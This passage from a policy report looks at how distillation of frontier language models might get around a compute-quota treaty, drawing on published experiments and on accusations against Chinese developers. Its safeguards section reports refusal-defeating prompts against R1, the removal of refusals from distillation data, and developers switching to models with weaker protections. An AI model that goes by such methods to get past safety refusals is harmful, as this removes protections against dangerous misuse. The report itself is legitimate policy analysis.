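| Chat questions (Arena-Hard) | 92.3 | 60.8 | 89.5 | 91.7 |
| Instructions over several turns and languages (Multi-IF) | 67.7 | 31.3 | 68.3 | 74.8 |

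The student model distilled from R1 scored 7 points below its teacher on the 2024 AIME but 20 points below on the 2025 exam, which did not exist when DeepSeek trained the models. The student's 72.6% on the 2024 exam therefore probably overstates how much of the teacher's skill it had acquired. The gap was even wider on general tasks.

The R1 student's weaker results may come from its narrow training data, the lack of reinforcement learning after distillation, training on text instead of probabilities, or its older base model. The figures cannot separate these causes. They do suggest that the student's size is not the reason, because QwQ-32B is no larger and scored about as well as R1 on everything in the table except science. Distillation alone does not explain the results either, because Qwen3-14B is also a distilled model. DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning to improve its students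 substantially. A state with a large, varied set of answers to train on and some compute left for reinforcement learning could expect to do better than the R1 student did.

### When ordinary training catches up

Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, ran what they believe is the largest controlled study of distillation. Their student models learned from a teacher's probabilities during the initial training on general text, not in later fine-tuning. The models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights and were trained on up to 512 billion tokens. The researchers measured loss on ordinary text, which is how badly a model predicts the next token.

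Their formula for the total cost shows why it matters who pays for the teacher:

```
FLOP ≈ 3·F(N_S)·D_S  +  F(N_T)·( a·D_S + b·3·D_T )
```

F(N) is the compute a model with N weights uses to make one prediction, about 2N. The subscripts S and T stand for student and teacher. The switch a is 1 if the student's developer supplies the compute for the teacher's predictions and 0 if not, and b does the same for the teacher's training. When the developer had to train a teacher for a single student, distillation always did worse than using all the compute to train the student directly. When a teacher already existed, distillation did better up to a certain compute budget, above which ordinary training caught up.

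Ordinary training catches up with distillation because a model trained on enough text can eventually reach the best level its size permits, while a distilled model also picks up its teacher's errors. The compute budget at which this happens rises with the size of the student. Distillation therefore helps most when a developer has little compute for the size of model it wants to train, which is the position a quota would put it in. Because the gain varies in this way, it can't be treated as a fixed multiple of a state's quota. A recipient with access to somebody else's teacher would also not need to use its own chips to train or run that teacher, which is the most favourable case in the study.

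These results apply only in part to distilling reasoning models through an API that returns only text. Such an API does not supply the probabilities these students learned from, and a lower loss on web text is not the same as skill at reasoning or programming. No one has published a similar law for this kind of distillation.

### Agents

Much of the value of current models comes from their work as agents, which carry out a task in many steps by reading files, running programs or using websites. Agents are trained on trajectories, which record each action, the reasoning behind it and its result. A single trajectory can be 32,000 tokens or longer.

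The best-documented saving here comes from Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, a project at the Allen Institute for AI. They wanted trajectories from any collection of code, including code without tests to check a solution. Their procedure picks a function at random and tells the teacher, vaguely, that something is wrong with it. The teacher makes a change and writes it up as a request of the sort programmers send each other. It then starts afresh with only that request and tries to make the same change again. The second attempt is scored by its overlap with the first:

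```
r = (lines of the first change that reappear in the second) / (lines in the first change)
```

Attempts with enough overlap go into the training set. At the scale they tested, strict checking gave no better results than loose checking.

With this method, a 32-billion-weight student solved 49.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 54.2% when it could process more text at once. Each task is a real problem report from open-source Python software, and a solution counts only if it passes the software's own tests. Producing the data and training the student took 40 GPU-days and cost about $2,000. The project estimates, from curves fitted to its own runs, that an earlier system trained by reinforcement learning cost 26 times as much for equal performance.

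Later work has raised the scores. *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) collected more than 200,000 trajectories in nine programming languages from two open-weight teachers, and its students solved 61.7% of SWE-bench Verified and 36.8% of the harder SWE-bench Pro. For agents that use websites, *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained a 9-billion-weight student on only 2,322 carefully filtered trajectories. On WebArena, a standard test, the student outscored GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leading models of 2024. It also improved on business software that was not in its training data. Limiting how much the teacher could reason made the trajectories both better and cheaper.

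Large student models can also learn from small datasets. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) trained models of 30 to 355 billion weights on selected parts of agent trajectories. After training on parts of fewer than 1,000 trajectories, the open-weight model GLM-4.7 was markedly better at writing apps in ArkTS, the language of Huawei's HarmonyOS, and 61% of its programs compiled. A model has much to gain from a few examples of a niche language like ArkTS, so the result is weak evidence about skills a strong model already has.

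Hard tasks supply less data than easy ones. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) found that two teacher models, Qwen3-Coder-480B and GLM-5, never produced a working solution to 70% and 65%, respectively, of the programming tasks in a common pool. The tasks a teacher never solved contributed nothing to the training set, because there was no successful trajectory to copy. A stronger teacher would solve more of them, which gives a recipient state a reason to want the newest model rather than last year's.

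### Style without ability, and what changed

Researchers were much less impressed with distillation in 2023. Several groups had fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and said these models nearly matched it. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this claim with base models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights and up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly conversations users had posted online. The fine-tuned models looked excellent at first, because human raters judged about 70% of their answers equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

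On benchmarks of factual questions, programming and broad knowledge, however, students trained on the general conversations did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse as the data grew. They had learned to write confident, well-organised answers like ChatGPT's, and raters without expert knowledge missed the errors. Using a larger base model helped far more than training on more answers.

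In one experiment in the same paper, however, imitation worked when the training data closely covered the task. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 examples resembling the questions in a single factual test, and a student model trained on them improved sharply, approaching ChatGPT's accuracy on that test. They argued that matching ChatGPT broadly would require a dataset closer in size to the one used for initial training, and they doubted that collecting it was worthwhile.

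Reasoning models gave imitators more to copy, because their traces show a method as well as a result. R1's answers to mathematics problems averaged 6,094 tokens. A method carries over to new problems better than a fact does. For example, a habit of checking calculations applies to any calculation.

Besides the traces, DeepSeek also had much better base models and a larger dataset, with 4.3 billion tokens, almost 30 times as many as the largest set in the 2023 experiments. By the 6ND rule, the biggest run by Gudibande and colleagues took about 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/300 of the compute in the worked example above. Their finding that a better base model helps more than additional imitation data has held up well, and it makes the open-weight models more important.

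### Limits from the student's size and knowledge

DeepSeek's family of students gives a rough picture of what size contributes. All of them trained on the same answers:

| Student | AIME 2024 | Graduate-level science | Programming problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
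| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1 itself | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

Among the Qwen students, most of the improvement on the AIME had been reached at 14 billion weights. The Llama student, built on a base model from Meta, was more than twice the size of the largest Qwen student. It did slightly worse in mathematics but better on the science questions, which depend more on factual knowledge. Some of the differences must come from the base models, since the two smallest Qwen students started from versions specialised in mathematics.

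Small models have the most to gain from distillation, because they struggle to improve without a teacher. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning from scratch on models with 7 and 16 billion weights, but they made no meaningful progress on the AIME and became repetitive as their answers grew longer. Larger models did improve. A state with a small quota is more likely to be training small models, so access to frontier models would be worth more to it than to a state with enough compute to train large ones.

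Busbridge and colleagues found, as in the work that Song and Zheng review, that students eventually got worse as the teacher improved. They attribute this to a difference in learning ability between teacher and student, which depends on training as well as size. A recipient limited to small students might therefore get more from a mid-range model than from the provider's best. Recipients could still make use of the stronger teacher by training a larger student within their quota or starting from a larger open-weight model.

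### How far a student can pass its teacher

Students sometimes match or outperform their teachers. In the SERA experiments, a student trained on about 8,000 trajectories from one large Python project, Django, matched its teacher at fixing problems in that project, at a cost of $1,300. Training on twice as many trajectories from other projects was not enough to match the teacher on Django. The Django-trained student had learned details of the project that the teacher had to look up each time.

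*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports a more extreme case. With a new training method, a student of 0.6 billion weights surpassed the 64.5% score of its 8-billion-weight teacher on puzzles in which some speakers always lie and others always tell the truth. With standard on-policy distillation, the student never reached that score, and its performance temporarily collapsed halfway through training.

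Both results concern narrow tasks. Shen and colleagues write that, in general, the teacher's ability largely sets the limit for the student, with only modest gains beyond it. They add that at the frontier, where no stronger teacher exists, further progress may require reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also concluded from its own comparison that distillation is economical, but that going further may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

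If so, a recipient state that relied on distillation would follow the provider and not overtake it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes a similar pattern for any improvement that makes training cheaper. Developers with moderate budgets reach a given capability after the leader, who has by then moved on to something better. This delay may be too short if the agreement is meant to keep a particular dangerous capability out of the recipient's hands, since the recipient would still get it, even if a year late. The delay is more tolerable if the goal is to preserve the provider's lead.

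The recipient can also use a distilled student as the starting point for its own reinforcement learning, after which the teacher's abilities no longer limit the student's. The compute quota again limits how far this can go. Wildeford and Bearman point out that the effect could compound for programming, because a model that is good at it can help write training code, produce data and run experiments for its successor.

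### Loss of the teacher's safeguards

Providers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with biological weapons, and monitor the requests they receive. Anthropic and Wildeford and Bearman both argue that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep these protections. Neither source gives measurements, but the argument fits how distillation works. A student model learns to refuse only if its training examples include refusals. A developer collecting programming trajectories has no reason to ask about pathogens, and one who did ask could delete the refusals.

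Some safeguards run outside the teacher model, so a student trained on the teacher's answers cannot learn them. DeepSeek, for example, screens R1's conversations with a separate system, and it tested R1 with and without that screening. On 1,120 safety questions, R1 gave unsafe answers 25% of the time alone and 8.5% with screening. When DeepSeek added wording designed to defeat refusals, the rates were 86% alone and 4% with screening. DeepSeek published no equivalent tests of R1's students, so these results show how much protection can depend on the provider's systems but not how much a student loses.

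Distillation transfers a teacher model's faults more easily than its safeguards. *Open-SWE-Traces* warns that its student models probably inherited their teachers' biases and systematic errors, since these appear throughout the trajectories. A recipient could add its own safeguards, and a government might want to, but the recipient would choose them and the provider state could not update them.

A capable distilled copy with weak safeguards could lower the provider's own release standards. Wildeford and Bearman note that several AI companies decide whether to release a model based on how much risk it adds to what is already available. The copy raises the existing level of risk, which makes a riskier release easier to justify.

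### Does distillation itself need advanced chips?

A chip quota would partly limit distillation if copying a model took many chips. Anthropic argues that American export controls limit distillation as well as ordinary training, because "executing this extraction at scale requires access to advanced chips". The company supports export controls and gives no figures for the claim.

The recipient needs no AI chips to collect the answers. The provider's computers generate them, and an ordinary computer can send the requests and save the results. At about four characters per token, 100 billion tokens of text take up about 400 gigabytes, which fits on one hard drive.

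Fine-tuning takes few chips by the standards of a national quota. At 40% of peak, 1,000 H100s would finish the larger example above, with 37 billion active weights and 100 billion tokens, in about 16 hours, and 100,000 would finish it in under ten minutes. Real projects involve many trial runs, so the final run understates the compute needed, but a hundred runs of the smaller example would still occupy 1,000 chips for only 11 days.

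Memory is a tighter constraint than speed for the largest student models. All 671 billion of R1's weights have to be in memory, although only 37 billion are used for any token. DeepSeek's instructions describe running the model on 16 H800s, and training all its weights takes several times as much memory as running it. A developer with a hidden cluster of 16 chips could distil into a 32-billion-weight student but not, by ordinary methods, into a model of R1's size. Anthropic's claim is therefore right about large students under a cap as low as the one in the draft treaty.

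It is also right about students that learn by practice. DeepSeek used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours to train a preliminary model and another 80 hours to train R1 itself. That much compute is out of reach for an unmonitored cluster of 16 chips, but not for a state allowed several thousand. Having the teacher grade the student's attempts does not remove the need for this compute, because the student still has to generate them on its developer's own chips. Serving the finished model to millions of people also takes chips, but a government that wanted it for its security services or for research would need far fewer.

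So a quota of thousands of chips would have almost no effect on plain imitation. It would mainly limit reinforcement learning, training base models and serving models to many users. It might even encourage imitation, because a developer short of chips has good reason to replace reinforcement learning on its own hardware with more answers from the teacher model. That moves the computation to the provider's data centres and increases API traffic.

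## The accusations against Chinese developers since 2025

China is the closest real case to a quota deal. Its developers face American chip controls and cannot buy model access from the leading American companies. Those companies and three US government agencies say Chinese developers have obtained access anyway, through false accounts and intermediaries. Nearly all the evidence comes from the accusers, who compete with the Chinese companies or make policy against them. The evidence is much stronger on how many answers the developers collected than on how those answers affected their models.

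### DeepSeek and R1 in 2025

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Later that month, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, which OpenAI's terms forbid. Bloomberg reported that in autumn 2024, security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had seen people they believed to be linked to DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. Neither company published its records, and heavy use of an API does not show what a customer did with the answers.

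In April 2025 the US House of Representatives' Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party said it was highly likely that DeepSeek had unlawfully distilled American models. The committee drew on a statement from OpenAI, so its finding is hardly independent confirmation. In that statement, OpenAI added that DeepSeek employees had extracted its models' reasoning and used the models to grade answers and filter training data.

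DeepSeek answered in September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of its R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the company's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They conceded that R1's base model had been trained on the web and so had taken in whatever AI-written text was already there.

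Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found this as convincing as anything a publication could offer. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, could not completely rule out that DeepSeek had used OpenAI examples. But other laboratories had tried to replicate the method, and he thought their results suggested that it was good enough to work without such examples.

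The replications are good evidence that DeepSeek could have made R1 without OpenAI's reasoning traces, but weaker evidence that it did so, and DeepSeek has not published its training data. Its denial is also narrower than the accusation, because it addresses copied examples and does not rule out using a rival's model to grade answers or filter data, which a developer can do without copying any of the model's reasoning.

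### From company complaints to government charges

In February 2026, three American companies published material on distillation within two weeks. OpenAI told the House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models, through routes that hid the source of the requests. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to extract the reasoning of its Gemini models, but did not name a Chinese company as the source.

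Anthropic made the most specific accusations. It said three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic linked accounts to companies through IP addresses, the technical data attached to requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms that had seen the same users. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff.

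Anthropic caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours, which suggests that MiniMax valued the new model much more than the previous one as a teacher.

The 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek are few by the standards of its own training. They equal less than a fifth of the roughly 800,000 examples it used to train the smaller models distilled from R1. Anthropic reported that some of DeepSeek's requests asked Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. Even if all 150,000 had done so, Claude would have supplied only slightly more than half as many judgements as DeepSeek collected for its own reward model.

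On 23 April the White House issued a memorandum on industrial-scale distillation, which until then mainly the companies had complained about. Two months later Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to US senators (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). It accused operators affiliated with Alibaba, the e-commerce group that develops the Qwen models, of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic called this the largest known attack of its kind on the company, according to a Reuters story on the letter carried by AsiaOne (2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*).

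The operators used almost 25,000 accounts over those 45 days. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges per day, which one person using a chatbot at work could easily match.

### The September advisory

In a joint advisory on 8 September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI officially accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies wrote that distillation was the core of how the six companies developed AI.

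They also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that knowing about them is a weaker charge than directing them. Under a quota deal, a state that only knew what its companies were doing could be asked to stop them, while a state that directed them would itself be breaking the agreement.

The advisory names the models each company used, but some of its details are inconsistent. According to the agencies, DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, before Grok 4, GPT-5 and all four Claude models on the list came out. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, after the period the agencies give. DeepSeek updated both V3 and R1 during 2025, so the agencies may mean the later versions.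 In that case, most of the list is irrelevant to the original R1, the subject of the 2025 dispute.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading, saying it omits the true cost of the data obtained through distillation. DeepSeek had itself written that the figure covered only V3's final training run and left out earlier research. Buying the answers used for distillation would not have added much. At OpenAI's list prices in late 2024, a billion tokens of output cost $10,000 from GPT-4o and $60,000 from o1, its first reasoning model. If distillation did contribute substantially to V3, the large cost missing from DeepSeek's figure is what OpenAI and others spent developing the models that produced those answers.

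### Anthropic's September figures

Anthropic published new counts the same month, in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026). It now accused seven Chinese developers and gave totals for five of them:

| Developer (models) | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | none | over 151 million | May to July |
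| Moonshot (Kimi) | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu, or Z.ai (GLM) | none | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | none | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no total | |
| SenseTime | none | no total | |

Alibaba's 151 million probably includes many of the 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter, because the two periods overlap.

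The totals rose steeply between February and September, but the campaigns may not have grown as fast. The totals cover different periods, and Anthropic improved its detection in the meantime, which would have raised the count even if the traffic had stayed the same.

The number of exchanges can also differ from the number of training examples. A software agent may make dozens of requests to finish one task, and most of Zhipu's requests asked Claude to clean up reasoning text that Zhipu had already collected. Even so, the volumes are large compared with what fine-tuning needs. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges yielded 1,000 tokens of usable text, the total would be 151 billion tokens. Training a model with 37 billion active weights once on all of it would take about 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of what the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows for post-training. A quota at that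 level would still have let Alibaba train on everything it is said to have gathered.

The developers got some of this material from users' conversations. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, presented the replies as the work of their own models, and saved exchanges for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model, then ran the saved conversations through Claude to produce training data. SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors, who had got them from intermediaries that log their users' conversations with Claude.

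Anthropic believes that MiniMax set up such an intermediary itself, through a shell company. Anthropic's evidence for MiniMax's purpose is circumstantial: the service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to any Chinese models, even MiniMax's own.

This relayed and resold traffic may be the most instructive part of the record for a quota deal. Under such a deal, the recipient's companies would pass on millions of requests from ordinary customers. These requests would be paid for and permitted, and a breach would occur only if someone trained a model on the saved replies.

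Anthropic states that Alibaba used the transcripts to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but does not explain how it traced them into those models. It could observe the requests on its own servers, but the training happened elsewhere. It may have had better evidence than request logs alone, because several of the accused companies also used Claude for engineering work. SenseTime, for example, had Claude write its distillation software and start and monitor training runs. Outsiders cannot check any of this, and the agencies published no traffic records either.

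Anthropic saw no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it had not opened to the general public. Restricting access to selected customers seems to have protected these models so far. But a provider that held back its best models in a quota deal would be offering less in return for the quota.

### The Chinese replies

China's commerce ministry has described distillation as a neutral and common technique. Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang dismissed the September advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web. None of the six companies named in the advisory responded to requests for comment. DeepSeek's statement to the Nature referees remains the most detailed reply from any accused developer, and it concerns one model from January 2025.

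The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, published a fuller rebuttal of the Alibaba accusation. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted Tian Feng, the former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic added to its list of accused companies three months later. Tian called distillation a widely adopted way of compressing models and said American companies were trying to "kick away the ladder" after climbing it themselves. His argument concerns Anthropic's motives and whether distillation is wrong, but does not address the 28.8 million exchanges. Alibaba did not respond to the newspaper.

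Both sides agree that distillation itself is a legitimate method. Anthropic defines "illicit" distillation as covert, industrial-scale extraction without permission, and says that stolen credit cards and login details usually make it possible. Such theft is a crime almost anywhere. Training on answers that a customer has paid for is mainly a breach of contract, because OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their output to develop competing models. An agreement that gave the recipient state lawful access would remove the need for false accounts and leave only the question of what customers may do with the answers.

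US Commerce Department officials raised the question with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026, warning that some of the collecting could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice and said it was open to acting where theft had occurred, but made no concrete commitment. This account comes from people familiar with the talks, whom Reuters interviewed for an investigation that AsiaOne carried on 17 November 2026 as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite*.

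### What Chinese documents show

For the same investigation, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. These sources are useful because the Chinese researchers, companies and officials who wrote them were mostly addressing readers in China and had no reason to support an American accusation. Reuters found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Researchers described getting answers, code and solutions to hard problems from American models, companies had built software to automate the work, and employers were hiring specialists to prepare the training material.

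One of the papers shows that distillation can require little data. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had a cheaper OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, translate them. This gave them 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to further train Qwen2.5-72B, an Alibaba model with 72 billion weights.

If the examples averaged 4,000 tokens and the model went through them three times, the training took about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the draft treaty's reporting threshold. The team no longer needed o1 once it had collected the answers. The researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

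Two later papers describe more systematic use. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers reported using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the material, then trained smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan reported using GPT-4o to write plans for groups of AI agents working together on programming problems. They used the plans to train a smaller model to organise such work.

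A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to teams short of computing power because they can pay for one expensive query and use the answer many times. Chinese government documents also encourage distillation to make AI cheap enough for manufacturers to use widely, but they do not tell companies to distil American models.

The documents confirm from the Chinese side that institutions including Alibaba trained models on the output of American models, but they do not confirm the scale that Anthropic reports. The experiments that Reuters describes are small, and the teacher models, o1 and versions of GPT-4, were well behind the frontier by 2026.

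### How much of China's progress distillation explains

A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In February, Anthropic took a position between these, writing that the Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models.

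The three agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the critical core of the companies' work. But the number of exchanges measures effort and intent rather than benefit. A company might collect 100 million answers because they are indispensable, or because they are cheap and might help a little. Anthropic has better evidence in principle, since it ran its own distillation experiments. It reports that fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected can significantly improve reasoning, coding and performance on agentic tasks. It also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges contained little on those subjects. Anthropic gives no figures for either finding, so they are hard to weigh against the published experiments.

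The history of the gap does not settle the matter. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 compared the best American and Chinese models on several standard tests:

| Test | American lead at the end of 2023 (percentage points) | At the end of 2024 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 17.5 | 0.3 |
| Questions with images (MMMU) | 13.5 | 8.1 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 24.3 | 1.6 |
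| Programming (HumanEval) | 31.6 | 3.7 |

The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", and most of this narrowing took place before or around that time. Earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed. The leading models were also close to full marks on some of these tests by the end of 2024, so the gap would have shrunk whatever the cause. Still, it is hard to attribute the narrowing mainly to the campaigns of 2025 and 2026.

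Measuring the gap in time avoids the problem of models reaching full marks. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months between 2023 and the beginning of 2026, with the lag ranging from four months to fourteen. Chinese developers would show a fairly steady lag if they were distilling each new American model soon after its release, but also if they were reading published research, downloading open weights and rediscovering methods themselves. Distillation may still have mattered by keeping the lag from growing as chip controls tightened, even if it didn't narrow the gap. Testing that would require knowing how Chinese developers would have done without distillation.

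Some of the progress clearly has other sources. Experiments on distilled models suggest that the quality of the base model is a major limit, and companies such as DeepSeek train their own base models on trillions of tokens. DeepSeek's work on reinforcement learning has in turn influenced other developers. Sun told Scientific American that almost all reinforcement learning work on language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way. The claim that distillation is the "main reason" for the progress therefore goes beyond the public evidence, which fits better with distillation contributing heavily to particular skills, above all reasoning, programming and agentic work, in models that the companies built on their own base models.

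### What happened when safeguards tightened

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to distil. This began something close to a cutoff of American models' outputs, which would be the best test of how much Chinese developers depend on them. Reuters reported the first consequences on 26 November, in a story carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

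Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion weights, in November but had not done so. One person familiar with the matter said the delay was partly due to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. The company had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year.

Moonshot had also slowed down, and a person familiar with the company blamed the safeguards, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Moonshot had begun to distil from Google's and Meta's models, which the same person said had become attractive substitutes with their latest releases.

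A new American chip rule took effect in the same month, and its consequences are easy to confuse with those of the safeguards. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres abroad that use American chips. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) explains that, since 19 November, suppliers have needed an export licence to provide such chips to any data centre outside the United States that gives Chinese companies computing power equivalent to more than about 750 H100s.

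The dates help separate the two effects. The rule had been in force for only a week when Reuters reported that GLM-5.5 was late, so it can hardly have caused much of the delay up to that point. One source expected the rule to delay the release further, to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot's prospects also depend mainly on the rule. The company trains its models on rented computers overseas. If it lost access to them entirely, the interval between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more, and its next flagship, Kimi K4, would then appear around the middle of 2027. That forecast is about access to chips, so it does not show how much the safeguards set Moonshot back.

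The two restrictions also affect different parts of model development. A developer limited to 750 rented H100s could still imitate a teacher model's answers, but would struggle to train a very large base model or run long reinforcement learning. Safeguards reduce the supply of answers but don't affect access to chips. A developer facing both restrictions would need its own reinforcement learning to replace the missing answers, but would no longer have the hardware for it.

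GLM-5.5's delay is at best suggestive evidence that Z.ai depends on answers from American models. Only one anonymous source linked the delay to better safeguards, saying they were "partly" the cause, and a model of 3 trillion weights could be late for many reasons. But if American answers had contributed nothing, better safeguards should not have delayed it at all. Z.ai was still able to release GLM-5.4 on 23 November. It based GLM-5.4 on an existing model with 750 billion weights and said that a new design let it match models several times larger. GLM-5.4 may itself contain skills distilled before the safeguards tightened.

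When two suppliers became difficult to use, Moonshot switched to two others whose models were good enough to serve as teachers. Anthropic says Zhipu did much the same earlier in the year, when it wanted data on cyber security tasks. Zhipu first tried Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model. When Fable's protections got in the way, Zhipu's staff moved to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

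A provider state with several leading AI companies would face the same problem under a quota deal. If it offered access to all of their models, a developer in the recipient state could collect answers from whichever capable model had the weakest protection. If one company tightened its rules, the developer would mostly switch to its competitors' models.

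## Rate limits, customer checks and monitoring of traffic

An American company that finds a Chinese AI developer among its API customers today does not have to prove that the developer is training on the answers. Anthropic, for example, sells no commercial access to its Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so such an account already breaks its rules. Much of the published evidence of distillation consists of signs of concealment, such as false accounts and intermediaries. A quota deal would turn these users into lawful customers. A Chinese address would no longer be a warning sign, and neither would heavy use, because the provider state would have promised it in return for the smaller quota.

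The companies' definitions of the offence also depend on permission. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines adversarial distillation as "systematic and unauthorized use" of one model's outputs or reasoning to train or improve another. Under a deal, the only breach would be training a model on the answers, probably on computers the provider cannot see. The provider would have to infer this training from the requests it receives, or make it impractical to collect enough answers to train on.

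### Whether a national cap could work

A cap on the recipient state's total use would be the simplest safeguard, but it could prevent distillation only if distillation made up a large share of the country's traffic. The 16 million distillation exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026 would total roughly 80 billion tokens, assuming 5,000 tokens per exchange for the request and answer combined.

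China's ordinary token use is thousands of times larger. Zhu's *China’s Daily Token Usage Jumps 40% in Three Months* reports an official figure of more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, up from 100 trillion at the end of 2025. For June, 观察者网's *激增1400倍的Token背后，中国大模型正在悄悄改变什么？* (2026) gives 175 trillion a day for the officially monitored core and a broader estimate of 500 trillion. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) describes the broader figure as total processing by models, so it should include both the text models read and the text they write.

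The table uses the lower June figure, which is more favourable to a cap. Most of these tokens go through Chinese models, so the last column is based on the assumption that only 1% of the traffic would move to the provider's models.

| Material collected | Tokens | Time China takes to use as many | Time at 1% of China's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers behind DeepSeek's distilled models | 4.3 billion | 2 seconds | 4 minutes |
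| The 16 million exchanges reported in February | 80 billion | 40 seconds | 66 minutes |
| The 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba | 755 billion | 6 minutes | 10 hours |

The assumed length of an exchange matters little. Software agents send long requests because they resend their earlier work at every step. Even if the 16 million exchanges averaged 50,000 tokens, the total would be 800 billion tokens, which China uses in under seven minutes.

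To keep a country from collecting 80 billion tokens in a year, a provider would have to cap the country's total use at about 219 million tokens a day. An everyday question takes about 1,000 tokens, according to 观察者网, so the cap would allow China one question a day for every 6,400 people. A coding agent that runs all day uses about 7 million tokens, so 31 such agents would use nearly all of the cap. A national cap low enough to stop distillation would therefore also stop nearly all ordinary use.

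The national total would also be of little use for detecting distillation. Alibaba's exchanges, spread over three months, would average about 8 billion tokens a day, or half a percent of the traffic in the 1% case. Official Chinese use grew by a quarter between March and June, so a change of that size would not stand out from that growth.

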